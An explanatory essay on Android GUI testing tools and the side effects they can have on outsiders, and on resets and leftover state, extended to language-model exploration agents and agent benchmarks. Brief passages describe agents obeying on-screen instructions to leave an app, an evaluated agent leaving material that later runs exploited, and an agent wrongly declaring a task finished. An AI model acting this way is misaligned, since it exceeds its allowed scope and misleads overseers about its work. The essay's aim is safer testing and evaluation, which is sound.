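In *Are We Really There Yet in an Industrial Case?* (2016), Zeng, Li and colleagues ran Monkey on WeChat for 18 hours at a time. They allowed only the WeChat package and pinned the app to the front of the screen because, they said, exploring other apps does nothing for WeChat's coverage. Monkey reached 19.5% of the lines of code. They then built a tool that finds and presses the buttons on a screen, and it reached 30.6%.

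In a follow-up study, *Towards Getting There in an Industrial Case* (2017), Zheng, Li and colleagues ran improved versions of that tool for 12 hours on WeChat's live servers, using newly registered accounts. They recognised that the tool might add nearby strangers as friends or send them money. To prevent payments, they didn't connect a bank card to the test accounts. This was a good safeguard because the accounts had no money to send, however often the tool pressed Pay. But it didn't stop the tool from sending friend requests to strangers who had not agreed to take part in a test.

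The tool also got stuck in a chat, tapping a line that read "Call failed". Each tap added another such line, which the tool treated as a new screen to explore. It was apparently trying to call the same contact repeatedly. The researchers fixed this by letting developers list buttons for the tool to skip, mainly because the taps weren't improving coverage.

Leaving out the bank card meant that after 12 hours the tool had missed 61 of the 71 screens with "wallet" in their names. One developer spent 48 hours working through 1,766 payment tests by hand, which reduced the number of missed screens to 16. The researchers also set up a mock server containing only test accounts, so that the tool could use the payment features without reaching a real customer.

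For an app like WeChat, a mock server works better than an allowlist because it limits who can receive Monkey's actions rather than which app can send them. It also takes much more work to build. Tencent, which makes WeChat, could build one, but an outside tester usually can't. A new account with no contacts and no money is easier to set up, but Monkey could still reach strangers through any feature that finds them.

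### The same limits on a language-model agent

An app allowlist works for a language-model agent as long as the phone or the testing software enforces it. Writing "stay inside this app" in the agent's instructions is weaker, because the agent may misunderstand them or follow an on-screen instruction to leave. Pinning also matters more for an agent than for Monkey, which finds the Wi-Fi switch only by accident, because an agent that reads "No connection" may open the panel deliberately to restore the connection.

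The WeChat problem also gets worse, since an agent can write a convincing friend request. On the web, an app allowlist is nearly useless because allowing the browser allows every website. The tester needs a list of allowed sites, but a form on an allowed site may still go to a person. For each entry on the list, the tester should check whom the agent could contact or charge through its signed-in account.

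Monkey's event percentages don't carry over to language-model agents, because a setting such as "2% system keys" describes a random draw and an agent chooses its actions for reasons. If it concludes that it needs the Call key, it will press it. Only a share of zero has an equivalent, which is leaving the action out of the set the agent can perform. But this prevents a result only if no other action leads to it, and an agent without a Call key can still tap the phone icon.

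Rate limits are useful for agents too, but they should count consequences, such as orders placed, rather than taps. An agent that takes ten seconds over each action is very slow compared with Monkey, but if an order takes five taps, it could still place 72 an hour. Preventing this would take a limit on orders, such as one a day, rather than on taps per second. A cap on the total number of events has the same weakness, because 500 steps is a short run for Monkey but enough for an agent to do a great deal.

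A seed is the least useful of these options for an agent. Fixing a language model's random choices won't reproduce a run if the model's host has updated it or the server sends back a different page. One different reply early on can change every action after it. Recording each action with the screen the agent saw is the practical substitute, because it lets an engineer work out what happened even when a replay fails.

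With a fixed seed, a tester can run Monkey against a mock server first and know exactly which inputs it will send to the real one. A language-model agent that behaved well on the mock server may choose differently on the live site, so its limits have to stay on for the real run.

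## Dynodroid, DroidBot and Sapienz: better exploration without a measure of harm

Monkey wastes many events, for example on taps that land on an empty part of the screen. Researchers built Dynodroid, DroidBot and Sapienz to waste fewer. These tools are better at finding buttons that do something, including buttons that send messages or delete data. But the scores that guide them measure how much code they run or how many screens, crashes or sensitive operations they find, and none gets worse when a test affects a stranger.

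### Dynodroid: sending only the events an app can handle

*Dynodroid* (Machiry, Tahiliani and Naik, 2013) describes a cycle of three steps. The tool observes which events are relevant, selects one, and executes it in an emulator. It then observes again, because the app may now show a different screen.

An event is relevant if it may run some of the app's code. Dynodroid finds relevant user actions by checking which items on the screen have code that handles a tap, a long press, a drag or typed text. Apps also register with Android to receive notices of system events, such as incoming text messages, and a modified copy of Android lets Dynodroid see those registrations. Android had 108 kinds of these notices at the time, and Dynodroid supported the 25 that popular apps used most.

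Dynodroid selects an event by drawing at random from the relevant ones, but it passes over each event a certain number of times before accepting it. That number starts at 1 for a tap and 2 for a system event, and it rises by 1 whenever Dynodroid selects the event. Dynodroid keeps separate numbers for each set of relevant events, so pressing Back many times on one screen doesn't make Back less likely on another.

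Suppose that only two events are relevant, a tap on Send and an incoming text. At first, Dynodroid accepts Send the second time it draws it, and the text the third time. The chance that it selects Send is the chance of drawing Send twice before drawing the text three times, which is 11/16. If it keeps selecting Send, the chance falls:

| Times Dynodroid has already selected Send | Chance that it selects Send next |
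|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 34% |

Machiry and colleagues designed the rule so that an event's chance of being chosen never reaches zero. This makes sense for finding faults, since a button that the tool never presses could trigger one. But it also means that a long run will probably press Send many times.

Typing is the one exception. Dynodroid gives it a score of −1, which means "never select", and instead fills in every text box on the screen just before it executes another event. A tester could also give the Send button a score of −1 with a small change to the code, but someone would first have to work out which buttons send something.

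By default, Dynodroid types the same arbitrary text into every text box. A messaging app would probably reject that text as a phone number, so the message would not be sent. But a tester can specify the text for a particular box, or pause the tool, sign in by hand and let it continue. These features help Dynodroid reach more code, but they also make it more likely to send a message to a real recipient.

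### Fewer events, but not fewer presses on Send

Machiry and colleagues compared Dynodroid with Monkey and with ten graduate students on 50 open-source apps. The students knew Android well and could read each app's code and check which parts they had missed. Average code coverage, based on the best run or student for each app, was 55% for Dynodroid, 60% for the students and 53% for Monkey.

Dynodroid's lead over Monkey in coverage was small. Its main advantage was that it needed fewer events, as Monkey took 20 times as many to reach its highest coverage. But Dynodroid spent about five times as long on each event, so it was probably closer to four times as fast. It also found nine faults in the 50 apps and six more in 1,000 popular free apps.

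Dynodroid doesn't necessarily cause fewer side effects by using fewer events, because many of the events it leaves out would have done nothing. For example, if Monkey needs 10,000 events and presses Send once in every 1,000, while Dynodroid needs 500 and presses Send once in every 50, each tool presses Send ten times.

### A simulated text is not a sent text

Dynodroid can simulate an incoming text message or call without anyone outside the emulator sending or receiving anything. For a text, it makes up a valid phone number and a message, then passes them to the app in the format Android uses for real messages. For a call, it sends the emulator a command that imitates ringing.

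One of the supported notices, "new outgoing call", has a misleading name. Android sends it to apps when a user places a call. Dynodroid imitates the notice with an invented number, without dialing it.

The app's response to a simulated event can still be real. An auto-reply app, for instance, might answer a simulated text message. An emulator has no phone line, so the reply would reach nobody, but on a phone with a working SIM card it could reach whoever owns the number. An app that copies incoming texts to a website could post the simulated one even from an emulator, if the emulator has internet access.

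Some of the apps in the 2013 study relied on the internet. Five of the nine faults in the open-source apps came from mishandling an empty response from an online service, so those apps were at least trying to contact a server.

Machiry and colleagues used a fresh emulator for every run, with only the default apps and the app under test installed. They also kept both tools out of other apps. They report no message or call that reached an outsider. They do report that in some apps, certain events made whole areas of the app unreachable for the rest of the run. This resembles state pollution, except that the change spoils the same run rather than a later one. They suggested reinstalling the app partway through or combining the results of several runs.

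### DroidBot: looking for sensitive behaviour

Dynodroid needs a modified copy of Android. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) point out in *DroidBot* that such tools are unsuitable for some jobs, including malware analysis. DroidBot works with ordinary Android and unmodified apps.

In *Improving dynamic analysis coverage in Android with DroidBot*, Li (2016) explains how DroidBot prepares a phone. The tool reads the app's file to find which permissions the app requests and which system notices it handles. It then adds fake contacts, call records and text messages and simulates a GPS signal, because some apps hide their sensitive behaviour on a phone that looks unused.

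DroidBot then starts the app and builds a UI transition graph as it explores. It reads the position and type of each item on the screen, so it can tap a button or swipe a list instead of touching random points. It prioritises events that it predicts will lead to a screen not yet in the graph. *Improve Dynamic Analysis Coverage in Android with DroidBot*, by Li, Lemoine and Gascon, gives an example in which DroidBot skips an advert because the graph already records which screen the advert opens.

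This preference partly protects against repeated side effects. Once DroidBot has recorded that Send leads back to the inbox, it is less likely to press Send again. The protection fails if each press creates a screen that looks new, as happened with the "Call failed" lines in WeChat.

But DroidBot has another strategy that makes side effects more likely. Li and colleagues designed it for malware analysis, so it can favour screens where sensitive behaviour occurs. In their example, it presses Activate rather than Cancel. They want a malicious app to misbehave during the test, when an analyst can see it.

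Li therefore measured success by the number of sensitive operations the app performed. A monitoring system called DroidBox logged 229 when DroidBot explored the app and 47 when Monkey did. These numbers don't measure harm, because some sensitive operations, such as reading a phone's identity number, don't change anything. But they show that a testing tool can monitor more than coverage and crashes. An ordinary tester could use a similar log to steer the tool away from risky operations.

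If the tester invents numbers at random for the fake contacts on a real phone, some may belong to real people, and a malicious app may text every contact. It is safer to use numbers that the tester owns or that phone regulators reserve for fiction.

### DroidBot on phones that could make real calls

In *Improving Dynamic Analysis of Android Apps Using Hybrid Test Input Generation*, Alzaylaee, Yerima and Sezer (2017) tested 1,222 malicious and 1,222 benign apps on real phones instead of an emulator. They used Monkey alone, DroidBot alone, and Monkey followed by DroidBot. The phones had internet access and SIM cards with some credit, so the apps could send texts and place calls.

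This setup could have affected outsiders. The researchers note that some Android malware texts premium-rate numbers without the user's approval. But they don't report how many texts the apps sent or calls they made, so the study shows only that they could have done so.

The researchers saw Monkey put phones in airplane mode "quite frequently" and sometimes turn off the Wi-Fi. The Wi-Fi usually stayed off, which could hide malicious behaviour that needed a connection. They therefore checked both settings before and after Monkey ran, so that DroidBot would start with a working phone.

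Running both DroidBot and Monkey was worthwhile because they triggered different behaviour. Among the malicious apps, 76 of the tracked functions appeared in different numbers of apps depending on the method. DroidBot triggered 49 of these functions in more apps than Monkey did, and Monkey triggered 23 in more apps than DroidBot.

### Sapienz: evolving whole test suites

DroidBot and Dynodroid choose one event at a time. *Sapienz* (Mao, Harman and Jia, 2016) instead takes the search-based approach, using a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II.

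Vogel, Tran and Grunske (2020), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Generating Test Suites for Mobile Applications*, give the details. A test suite consists of five sequences of 20 to 500 events each. Sapienz starts with 50 suites, runs them all, and then repeats three steps:

1. It creates 50 new suites, either by swapping sequences between two existing suites or by shuffling and splicing the sequences within one.
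2. It runs the new suites on the app and records their coverage, crashes and length.
3. It keeps the best 50 of the 100 old and new suites.

Sapienz also uses motif genes, each of which stands for a pattern of several events. A typical pattern fills in a form and then submits it. Testers can define these patterns in advance or take them from the way people use an app, according to Alshahwan, Gao and colleagues (2018) in *Deploying Search Based Software Engineering with Sapienz at Facebook*. Genie, a later testing tool, borrowed the idea and is more likely to press OK than Cancel after filling in the text boxes in a dialog, according to *Fully Automated Functional Fuzzing of Android Apps for Detecting Non-crashing Logic Bugs* (2020).

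Motif genes make a big difference on forms. Suppose a screen offers eight equally likely actions: filling in one of three text boxes, pressing Submit, and four others. The chance that four random actions in a row fill in all three boxes and then press Submit is 6/4,096, or about 1 in 683. A single motif gene can carry out the whole sequence. It can therefore find faults that random events would rarely reach, but it can also submit an order or a message that they would rarely complete.

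### How well Sapienz works, and why

Sapienz found 558 previously unknown crashes in 1,000 popular apps. It also beat Monkey and Dynodroid on coverage, crashes found and the length of the tests that caused the crashes, according to Arcuschin Moreno's *Una Evaluación Empírica del Enfoque de Sapienz para la Generación Automática* (2018). But Arcuschin Moreno notes that the original evaluation didn't show which parts of Sapienz were responsible for these results.

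In 2021, *An Empirical Study on How Sapienz Achieves Coverage and Crash Detection* tested the parts of Sapienz separately. Motif genes improved coverage with both evolutionary algorithms and random search. They also helped find more crashes, but that gain wasn't statistically significant. NSGA-II had no clear advantage over the other algorithms and found about as many crashes as random search.

Sapienz's coverage therefore seems to come more from motif genes than from evolution. Submitting completed forms, as motif genes do, is also one of the most likely ways for a test to cause side effects that reach another person.

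Facebook adopted Sapienz in September 2017 and used it to test every change to its Android app. By 2018, engineers had fixed at least about 75% of the crashes it reported. Alshahwan and colleagues also describe a proxy server that marks every request from Sapienz, so that Facebook's servers can recognise these requests and divert any that might affect the live service. Facebook's later WW system separated simulated users from real ones more elaborately.

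The proxy protects Facebook's users without changing how Sapienz searches. Sapienz doesn't lower a suite's score for trying to post something publicly, and Facebook relies on its servers to intercept the post. A tester who runs Sapienz on another company's app can mark the requests, but that company's servers will ignore the mark.

### Documented incidents and mere capability

The evidence of harm from these tools is thin, especially for DroidBot and Sapienz.

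| Test | What could have affected outsiders | What the researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Dynodroid in an emulator | Requests to online services | Events that closed off parts of an app, but no contact with outsiders |
| DroidBot with DroidBox | Any traffic that the sandbox let through | 229 sensitive operations by apps |
| Monkey and DroidBot on real phones | Texts, calls and internet traffic | Changes to airplane mode and Wi-Fi by Monkey, but no count of texts or calls |
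| Sapienz on Facebook's app | Requests to Facebook's servers | A way to divert requests, but no accident that prompted it |

There is even less evidence of corrupted data. The closest case is in the Dynodroid study, where some areas were closed off, but Machiry and colleagues don't say whether those events damaged any data.

The lack of reported accidents is weak evidence of safety, because these researchers had little reason to look for them. The Sapienz prototype saves coverage reports, crash reports and the events in each test. An engineer could learn from these files that Sapienz pressed Send, but not whether anyone received the message. Repeating the experiments with better records would also be hard. *PADRAIG* (2026) notes that Facebook's version of Sapienz is closed source and that the public version no longer works on newer Android releases.

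The case for worrying about these tools therefore rests mainly on what their scores reward, and Sapienz has the most explicit score.

### Why Sapienz prefers the suite that sends a message

Sapienz gives each test suite *t* three scores:

- *c(t)*, the coverage, which it tries to maximise
- *f(t)*, the number of crashes, which it tries to maximise
- *l(t)*, the length of the test sequences, which it tries to minimise because short tests are easier to debug

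One suite dominates another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. NSGA-II gives the best rank to the suites that no other suite dominates, and keeps better-ranked suites first.

Suppose two test suites for a messaging app both write a message to a contact and trigger the same crash elsewhere in the app. The only difference is that Suite A cancels the message and Suite B sends it.

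| | Suite A: Cancel | Suite B: Send |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code covered | 600 | 601 |
| Crashes | 1 | 1 |
| Average sequence length | 40 | 40 |
| Messages sent | 0 | 1 |

Suite B dominates Suite A because it covers one more line and is equal on the other two scores. If Sapienz has room for only one of them, it keeps B, regardless of the number of messages.

In a real app, the gap would usually be larger, since sending a message tends to run more code than cancelling one. Sapienz also scores each suite on all the lines it covers, including those other suites have already covered. Pressing Send can therefore raise every suite's score, and the search can favour the same side effect repeatedly.

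Vogel and colleagues ran Sapienz for 40 generations, which means running up to 2,050 test suites, including the first 50. If one suite in ten sends a single message, the run sends up to 205 messages. The researchers also found that the search stagnated after 25 generations, so the last 15 would send up to 75 of those messages for little benefit.

### Adding a penalty

The obvious fix is to add a fourth score, *s(t)*, that counts side effects, and have Sapienz minimise it. Changing the scores isn't difficult. Gereziher, Gebrekrstos and Gay, in *Search-Based Test Generation Targeting Non-Functional Quality Attributes of Android Apps*, propose a search that lets testers add goals such as lower resource use. Alshahwan and colleagues tried removing the score for length. In early trials, this version of Sapienz found 90 distinct crashes, compared with 57 for the normal version, but it was 21% slower.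 In a longer comparison under working conditions, it found few extra crashes and reported fewer per unit of time. Engineers could test a side-effect score in the same way.

But a fourth score wouldn't remove Suite B. B is better on coverage and A is better on side effects, so neither dominates the other and both get the same rank. Within a rank, NSGA-II favours variety and gives priority to the suites at both extremes of each score, so it would give priority to the suite with the most side effects.

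Subtracting a penalty from coverage works better in the toy example. The new score is *c(t)* − *λs(t)*, where *λ* is the number of lines subtracted for each side effect. If *λ* is 10, A scores 600 and B scores 591, so A now dominates B. But if sending a message opens screens with another 200 lines of code, B scores 791 and beats A again. If B finds one more crash than A, A can't dominate it at any value of *λ*, because crashes have a separate score.

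A strict rule is more reliable. Sapienz could rank every suite that causes a side effect below every suite that causes none, whatever their other scores. This discourages testing the code behind Send, but if the engineer replaces the real server with a stand-in, a suite can press Send without causing a side effect. The rule then penalizes only the side effects that the engineer couldn't contain.

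Even the strict rule can't prevent the first accident, because Sapienz has to run Suite B to find out that the suite sends a message, and by then the contact may have read it. The same is true of suites that Sapienz later discards. The penalty can only make repeats less common.

Sapienz can also derive a harmful test suite from one that has done no harm. Suppose a sequence presses Send while the message is empty, so the app refuses, and then types some text. Sapienz may shuffle these events into a sequence that types the text first and then sends it.

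### What the penalty has to measure

A penalty works only if the tool can detect side effects, and some are much easier to detect than others. Texts and phone calls go through known Android functions, which a monitor can watch. *DroidMate-2* (Borges, Hotzkow and Zeller) presents a testing tool that can monitor or block an app's use of sensitive resources. Where blocking is possible, it is better than a penalty because it stops a text before it leaves the phone.

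Internet traffic is harder to judge, for the same reason it is hard to guard automatically. Facebook's engineers counted the requests Sapienz sent to the servers as a check that the system was running properly, but using that count as a penalty would punish harmless browsing. A better measure would come from comparing the account on the server before and after each test suite, or from having the server report every change it makes.

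The tool also needs a record of what the app does without any input. A messaging app may mark its user as online as soon as it opens. The strict rule would then count every suite as harmful and could not distinguish between them. Li's experiment included a control for this, in which the researcher started the app and did nothing. Subtracting the effects of an idle run leaves those that the test probably caused.

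A delayed action can make the wrong suite look responsible. If the phone is offline when Suite B presses Send, the app may store the message and send it when the connection returns, perhaps while Suite A is running. Emulators that share an account cause a similar problem, because the account's history doesn't show which one made a change. One solution, suggested by Facebook's proxy, is to mark each request with the suite that caused it. The app would have to keep that mark with any message it stores.

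Finally, the count of side effects needs weights, because otherwise deleting a dummy note would count the same as calling the emergency services. The recipient matters too, since a text to the tester's second phone harms nobody. A tester could give effects inside the test accounts a weight of zero and apply the strict rule to everything else.

Gaps in measuring side effects are a bigger problem for a search than for random testing. If the monitor detects texts but not messages sent over the internet, a test suite that sends internet messages gets a perfect side-effect score and credit for all the extra coverage. Sapienz would keep that suite and build new ones from it. Monkey chooses its inputs at random, so the gap would not make it more likely to send internet messages.

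### Rewarding a language-model agent for what it learns

The same problem arises when a developer rewards an exploration agent for finding new screens or describing more of an app's features. Sending a message usually reveals more of the app than cancelling it, so the reward favours Send. Some language-model systems build directly on DroidBot, but systems that don't can have the same problem.

Unlike Sapienz, an agent can estimate a side effect before it acts. A developer could subtract a penalty for the predicted effect before each tap, then measure the actual effect and use the difference to improve later predictions. The measurement is still necessary because it shows when the agent's prediction was wrong.

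The reward should also stop after the first discovery. An agent that has pressed Send once and recorded the result learns little from pressing it again. Sapienz, by contrast, gives each test suite full credit for covering the same lines of code. But if the developer deletes the agent's notes between runs, or ten agents explore the same app without sharing notes, the Send button will be new to each run or agent.

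Language-model agents don't need motif genes, because they can already fill in a form before submitting it. That makes the choice of test data more important, because a phone number an agent invents may belong to someone. The developer should supply a test identity and block any submission that contains other contact details.

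## What one run leaves for the next: resets and their limits

A testing tool that starts with data left by an earlier run may report a fault the app doesn't have or miss a real one. The usual remedy is to reset the app or the device between runs. This works well for data stored on the device, but it doesn't reset data on a company's servers, and it can leave an exploration agent with notes that no longer match the app.

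### A new emulator for every run

In their 2015 comparison, Roy Choudhary and colleagues used a new emulator for every run, up to 4,760 in all, so changes made in one run couldn't affect the next. If Monkey had turned off the Wi-Fi and the next tool had started on the same emulator, that tool would have scored worse because of the lost connection, and Monkey's lead in coverage would have been poor evidence that it was the better tool.

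But they didn't recommend this for everyday testing. They thought every tool should reuse its environment to save time, as long as the results stayed accurate. Dynodroid and another tool, A3E, could partly do this by uninstalling the app and deleting its data, though changes elsewhere on the device remained.

Frequent resets can also slow a tool down. GUIRipper, for example, often restarted the emulator from a saved copy to return to its starting screen. The other tools reached their maximum coverage within five to ten minutes, but GUIRipper took longer, probably because of these restarts.

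One useful feature of GUIRipper was that testers could prepare several starting states by hand. A tool can't test the Reply button in an email app with an empty inbox, even though that state is clean. A good reset returns the app to a state that contains the data needed to test its features.

A new emulator also did not protect people outside the test. No tool blocked operations such as sending emails from a valid account or making critical changes to a real social-network account. These take effect on a server, so destroying the emulator afterwards doesn't undo them.

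### Polluters and victims

The best evidence on how leftovers distort results comes from ordinary automated tests, which are short programs that each check one piece of code. Developers often run thousands of them in a row without a reset. Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues (2025) explain the standard terms in *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript*. A polluter is a test that changes something it shares with other tests, such as a file. A victim passes alone but fails after a polluter. A brittle test fails alone and passes only after another test has set up what it needs.

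In a notes app, a test that deletes every note is a polluter, and a test that edits the first dummy note is its victim. A test that opens a note called "Shopping" is brittle if it relies on an earlier test to create that note.

In *Empirically Revisiting the Test Independence Assumption*, Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected, from the bug trackers of five large software organisations and projects, 96 tests whose results depended on the order in which tests were run. In 94 cases the result was a false alarm. In 2003, for example, a user of the programming tool Eclipse reported 49 failing tests. Eclipse's graphics code allows only one "Display" object at a time, and the user had first run other tests that created one and never removed it. The developers took more than a month to realise that the code was working as intended.

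The other two tests missed a real fault in the Apache CLI library, where one variable had no proper value until some code called a reset function. Both tests would have exposed the fault on their own, but they passed because earlier tests always called the function first. Users reported the fault several times from March 2004, and the developers took three years to work out what was happening. A missed fault is worse than a false alarm because nobody investigates a test that passes.

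Developers didn't always remove the dependence when they found it. They changed code to fix 38 of the 96 tests, added explanatory comments for 49 and left nine alone. In 28 of the 38 fixes, they just specified the order of the tests. That works for a fixed list of tests but not for a random GUI testing tool, which has no set order.

Zhang and colleagues also searched four programs for dependent tests. Trying every pair of tests in both orders was impractical because the largest program had 3,875 tests, or about 15 million ordered pairs, which would have taken around 58 days to run. Running the whole list in 1,000 random orders took about an hour and a half and found every human-written dependent test that the other methods found, plus four that showed up only when three tests ran in a particular order.

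The search found 29 dependent tests among 4,176 human-written ones, or 0.7%. For tests written by a program, the paper reports 20%, but its results table lists only 345 of 6,330, or about 5%. By either figure, the generated tests were much more likely to be dependent, because the generator often didn't set up what the code needed. Tools that explore apps have a similar problem. Monkey, for example, doesn't undo its changes when it finishes.

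### Finding the polluter before it has a victim

Reordering tests finds a polluter only if a victim already exists. Gyori and colleagues built a tool, PolDet, to look for polluters directly. It compares the shared memory and files before and after each test and reports any difference.

Developers of Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, added a test that changed a shared folder path and didn't change it back. No other test used the path, so nothing failed. Later they added a test that did use it, which passed because it happened to run first. Then Java 7 made the order unpredictable, and the newer test began to fail seemingly at random. PolDet, a tool that detects tests that leave shared state changed, could have reported the first test as soon as the developers wrote it.

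PolDet flagged 324 of 6,105 tests in 26 Java projects. The researchers inspected these and judged that 194 could realistically affect another test. Many of the others had changed something no ordinary test would detect, such as an internal counter. Only eight tests polluted files. PolDet made the tests take about 4.5 times as long on average, and over 1,000 times as long in one project. But developers can save time by running it only on new tests, since an earlier study by the group found that 78% of polluting tests had done so since they were first written.

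An engineer could compare a phone before and after a GUI testing run in the same way. The false reports suggest that someone would first have to decide which differences matter, because an app may update its "last opened" time on every run. PolDet's bigger limitation is that it doesn't check databases or anything reached over a network, where many apps keep their important data.

Mocks, which are stand-ins for real components, can also pollute later tests. Hashemi and colleagues shuffled the tests of 81 JavaScript projects and found 55, in ten of the projects, whose results depended on the order. Shared files caused 13 of these. The other 42 arose because one test had changed a mock that another test then used.

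A mock server protects outsiders from a test, but it can still carry data from one run into the next. A mock shop that still holds yesterday's orders affects today's run just as a real shop would, though the tester controls the mock and can reset it.

### From a restart to a wiped phone

*Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* (2025) also describes cleaners, which are tests that happen to restore the shared state between a polluter and its victim. A reset does the same job deliberately. Android testers have five main kinds, listed here from the cheapest to the most thorough:

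| Reset | What it undoes | What it misses on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the app | Anything held only in memory, such as a half-finished form | Anything the app has saved |
| Clear the app's data | The app's own files, settings and sign-in | Shared photos, contacts and system settings |
| Reinstall the app | The same, plus a changed app version | Shared photos, contacts and system settings |
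| Restore a snapshot | Every change to an emulated phone since the engineer saved the copy | Nothing, unless the copy was already polluted |
| Wipe the phone | All user data and settings on a real phone | Updates to the operating system |

None of the five undoes a change on a server.

Clearing an app's data or reinstalling the app returns it to its first-launch state, so the tester has to sign in again and recreate any dummy notes. Reinstalling can fail to reset the app because Android may restore the old data from a cloud backup. Turning backups off prevents this.

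A snapshot restores the dummy notes and the sign-in together. But it also preserves any pollution present when the engineer saved it. If the Wi-Fi was off at that moment, every later run starts offline.

Snapshots can be fast. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a set of tasks for agents on Apple computers, starts a new virtual machine for each task and has it ready within 30 seconds. All the machines share one base image that never changes. Each machine writes its changes to a separate layer, and deleting that layer resets the machine. *LegacyWorld* (2026) does much the same for Windows.

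A 30-second reset adds less than 1% to an hour-long run but 50% to a one-minute task. Resets slow very short tests even more. In the 2014 study, the program with 3,875 tests took 11 seconds to run them all in one process and 1,265 seconds with a new process for each test. Across the programs, starting a new process for every test made testing 10 to 138 times slower. So it makes sense to use a quick reset between short tests and a thorough one between long runs.

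*OS-Omni* (2026), which tests agents on five operating systems, restores or copies a whole saved machine on Linux, Windows, macOS and iOS. On Android, it resets the app and the device through commands sent from a computer. Resetting by command is probably faster, but it cleans up only what the person who wrote the commands thought to include.

Real phones have no convenient equivalent of an emulator snapshot. An ordinary factory reset wipes them, but someone then has to tap through the welcome screens and allow the test computer to connect again. For a lab with hundreds of phones, this is a lot of tapping. Android 10 therefore added Test Harness Mode, which an engineer starts with one command:

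```
adb shell cmd testharness enable
```

According to Android, the command wipes all user data but keeps the keys that let the test computer control the phone, storing them in a part of memory that survives the wipe. The phone then skips the set-up screens, so a test can begin as soon as the phone starts.

The mode also turns off automatic updates, automatic account syncing, and the checks on newly installed apps, any of which could interfere with a test. With syncing off, the phone is less likely to download polluted data as soon as the tester signs in, but an app that fetches its own notes will probably still do so.

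Before a thorough reset, an engineer investigating a crash should save a copy of the polluted state, because it may be impossible to recreate. In *Can You Mimic Me?*, Song, Mansur and colleagues (2025) found that repeating a run with the same seed failed to reproduce up to 74% of crashes found by automated tools. Longer pauses between actions barely helped. Leftover state may not be the cause of these failures, but the failures are a good reason not to rely on a replay.

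### Google's crawler and the developers' databases

Google Play, the Android app store, tests many apps on phones in Google's lab before their release. A crawler types, taps and swipes in the app for several minutes, and then the lab uninstalls it. According to Google, developers can supply a script of actions for the crawler to perform before it explores the app as usual.

Uninstalling the app cleans the phone, but any account the crawler created stays in the developer's live database. Magnus, in *check if android app is running on a google test device*, reported seven new users on a server seconds after uploading an app version that nobody else could access. Magnus then checked for a setting that is supposed to identify Google's test phones, but this didn't work. Demant (2023) counted about 500 anonymous accounts for an app still in internal testing.

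These developers guessed that Google's tests were responsible. The best evidence is in a discussion called *random users showing up in the firestore authentication console*, where one developer published a new test version as an experiment and saw accounts appear shortly afterwards. Another developer was doubtful because the app creates a data record whenever someone first signs in, and these users had none. The crawler probably explains many of these accounts, but perhaps not all.

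Fake accounts do little harm compared with a call to the emergency services, but they distort a new app's user numbers, and the developer has to work out which ones are safe to delete.

One reply to Demant suggested adding an email sign-in and giving Google a test account. That should replace hundreds of accounts with one, but it could introduce state pollution because every crawl would share that account. If one crawl deletes the account's notes, the next crawl starts without them. The developer would need to restore the test account on the server before each upload.

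### Leftover state in agent benchmarks

Researchers who compare language-model agents have the same problem as Roy Choudhary and colleagues. They run agents on a set of tasks, called a benchmark, and count how many each agent completes, but leftovers from one attempt can make the next easier or harder.

Some benchmarks report the chance that an agent succeeds at a task several times in a row. If an agent adds milk to a shopping list 80% of the time from a clean start, and the list is reset before each attempt, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Without resets, a success on the first attempt leaves the milk on the list, and the next two attempts pass even if the agent does nothing, so the benchmark would report 80%.

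This kind of carryover has happened in practice. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) cites a report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. During the institute's tests of hacking skills, one agent left behind instructions and other material that later runs found and used. The later results therefore didn't show what an agent could do by itself.

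Casheekar and Tangirala also show that a reset can come too early. They replayed fixed actions in pairs of runs, without a language model. The first run sent a server a request to change a value and then ended. The second began with the correct value, but the server sometimes applied the first run's change late and overwrote that value.

| How the second run started | Pairs in which the first run affected the second |
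|---|---|
| Both runs shared the server's data | 150 of 200 |
| Each run had its own data on the server | 0 of 200 |
| The researchers waited for the change, restored the value and checked it | 0 of 200 |

The 150 pairs were all the ones in which the server delayed the change, even by only 25 milliseconds. The researchers chose the delays, so the figure doesn't show how common the problem is. But the same thing could easily happen with a notes app if an engineer restores the notes on a test server while a request to delete them is still in the queue. The server would then delete the restored notes. The engineer should wait for the queue to empty before restoring anything.

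Benchmark authors seem to think more about resets than about unfinished operations. In the public descriptions of ten benchmarks, Casheekar and Tangirala found a clear rule about resetting or keeping state in eight. None had a complete rule about unfinished operations, although two didn't need one. Only three gave clear evidence that their runs were separate. A single reviewer made these judgements, and some benchmarks may have safeguards that their descriptions omit.

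Leftovers can also change which agent looks best. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, gave five coding agents the same tasks from two starting points. One was clean. The other contained the work of an earlier agent that had wrongly declared the task finished. On one set of tasks, success fell by between 20.6 and 53.5 percentage points:

| Agent | Success from a clean start | Success from the leftover work |
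|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

Qwen-3.8-Flash went from last place to second. The researchers deliberately chose faulty leftovers, so an accidental one would usually do less damage. But the experiment shows that poor resets could make a benchmark rank agents in the wrong order.

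### The deleted notes and the false record

Resetting the phone also doesn't clear an exploration agent's record of what it has learned, which is stored elsewhere. Suppose the agent is exploring a notes app with 12 dummy notes. It taps Delete All to find out what the button does. It then searches for "milk", sees no results, and records that search returns nothing.

The engineer restores a snapshot of the phone, which brings back the 12 notes but doesn't remove the false statement about search. Restoring the snapshot also does some harm, because it removes the empty list that would have explained the result.

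Later, a user asks the agent to find a note about milk. The agent reads its record, skips the search box and scrolls through the list. This only wastes time if there are 12 notes, but with 2,000 the agent may give up and tell the user that the note doesn't exist. The mistake can also last a long time, because an agent that avoids search never sees it work.

Test researchers would call the exploration run the polluter and the user's task the victim. A tool like PolDet would find no difference if it compared the phone before the run and after the reset, so the engineer also has to compare the agent's record.

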